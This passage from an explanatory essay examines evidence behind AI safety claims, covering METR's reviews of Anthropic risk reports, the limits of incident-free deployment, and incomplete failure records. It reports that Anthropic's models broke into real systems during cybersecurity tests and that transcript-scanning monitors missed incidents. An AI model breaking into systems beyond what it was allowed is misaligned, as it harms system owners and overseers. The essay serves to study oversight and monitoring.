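A conclusion that rests on limited capability doesn't depend on knowing what goals the model has learned, and it stops applying when a more capable model arrives. If METR is right, the combined evidence from training, final tests and monitoring was not strong enough to support the conclusion by itself. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

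METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

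METR had much more access to non-public data when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that models available in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic may not have noticed the change in time.

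### Missing comparisons and unreported failures

A period of use without a disaster is evidence that a system is safe. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without any known major incident. But nobody knows what would have happened in those weeks with a different model, or with the same model and weaker safeguards. The absence of known incidents may be due to good learning, good monitoring, cautious users or a lack of opportunity.

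The usual remedy is a control group, which systems in use rarely have. A hospital could run the originally approved version of its stroke software alongside the updated one and compare their readings of the same scans. This would separate the effect of the updates from the effect of a change in the patients. The comparison works less well for an aircraft or an agent, because each action changes what happens next. If the old version proposes a different action from the one taken, the results of its proposal can't be observed.

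Records of failures are also incomplete, which can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the email filter handles 10,000 messages, blocks all 400 from the user's bank, and lets 20 junk messages through. The user flags the 20 but never sees the 400. The error rate calculated from complaints is 0.2%, while the true rate is 4.2%. The filter also learns from those complaints, so it gets no correction for its worst mistake. If it delivered a random one in fifty of the messages it blocks, about eight from the bank would get through, enough for somebody to notice.

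A doctor who trusts a wrong reading from a medical device may never discover the error, and so never report it. The FDA warns that its public database of adverse events cannot be used to calculate how often these events happen, because reports may be missing and nobody records the total number of uses.

Complete logs avoid some of this, but somebody still has to find the failures in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard that can be. The company first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January.

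Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of the scan, because one that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so finding them is poor evidence that the scan would detect a different kind of failure.
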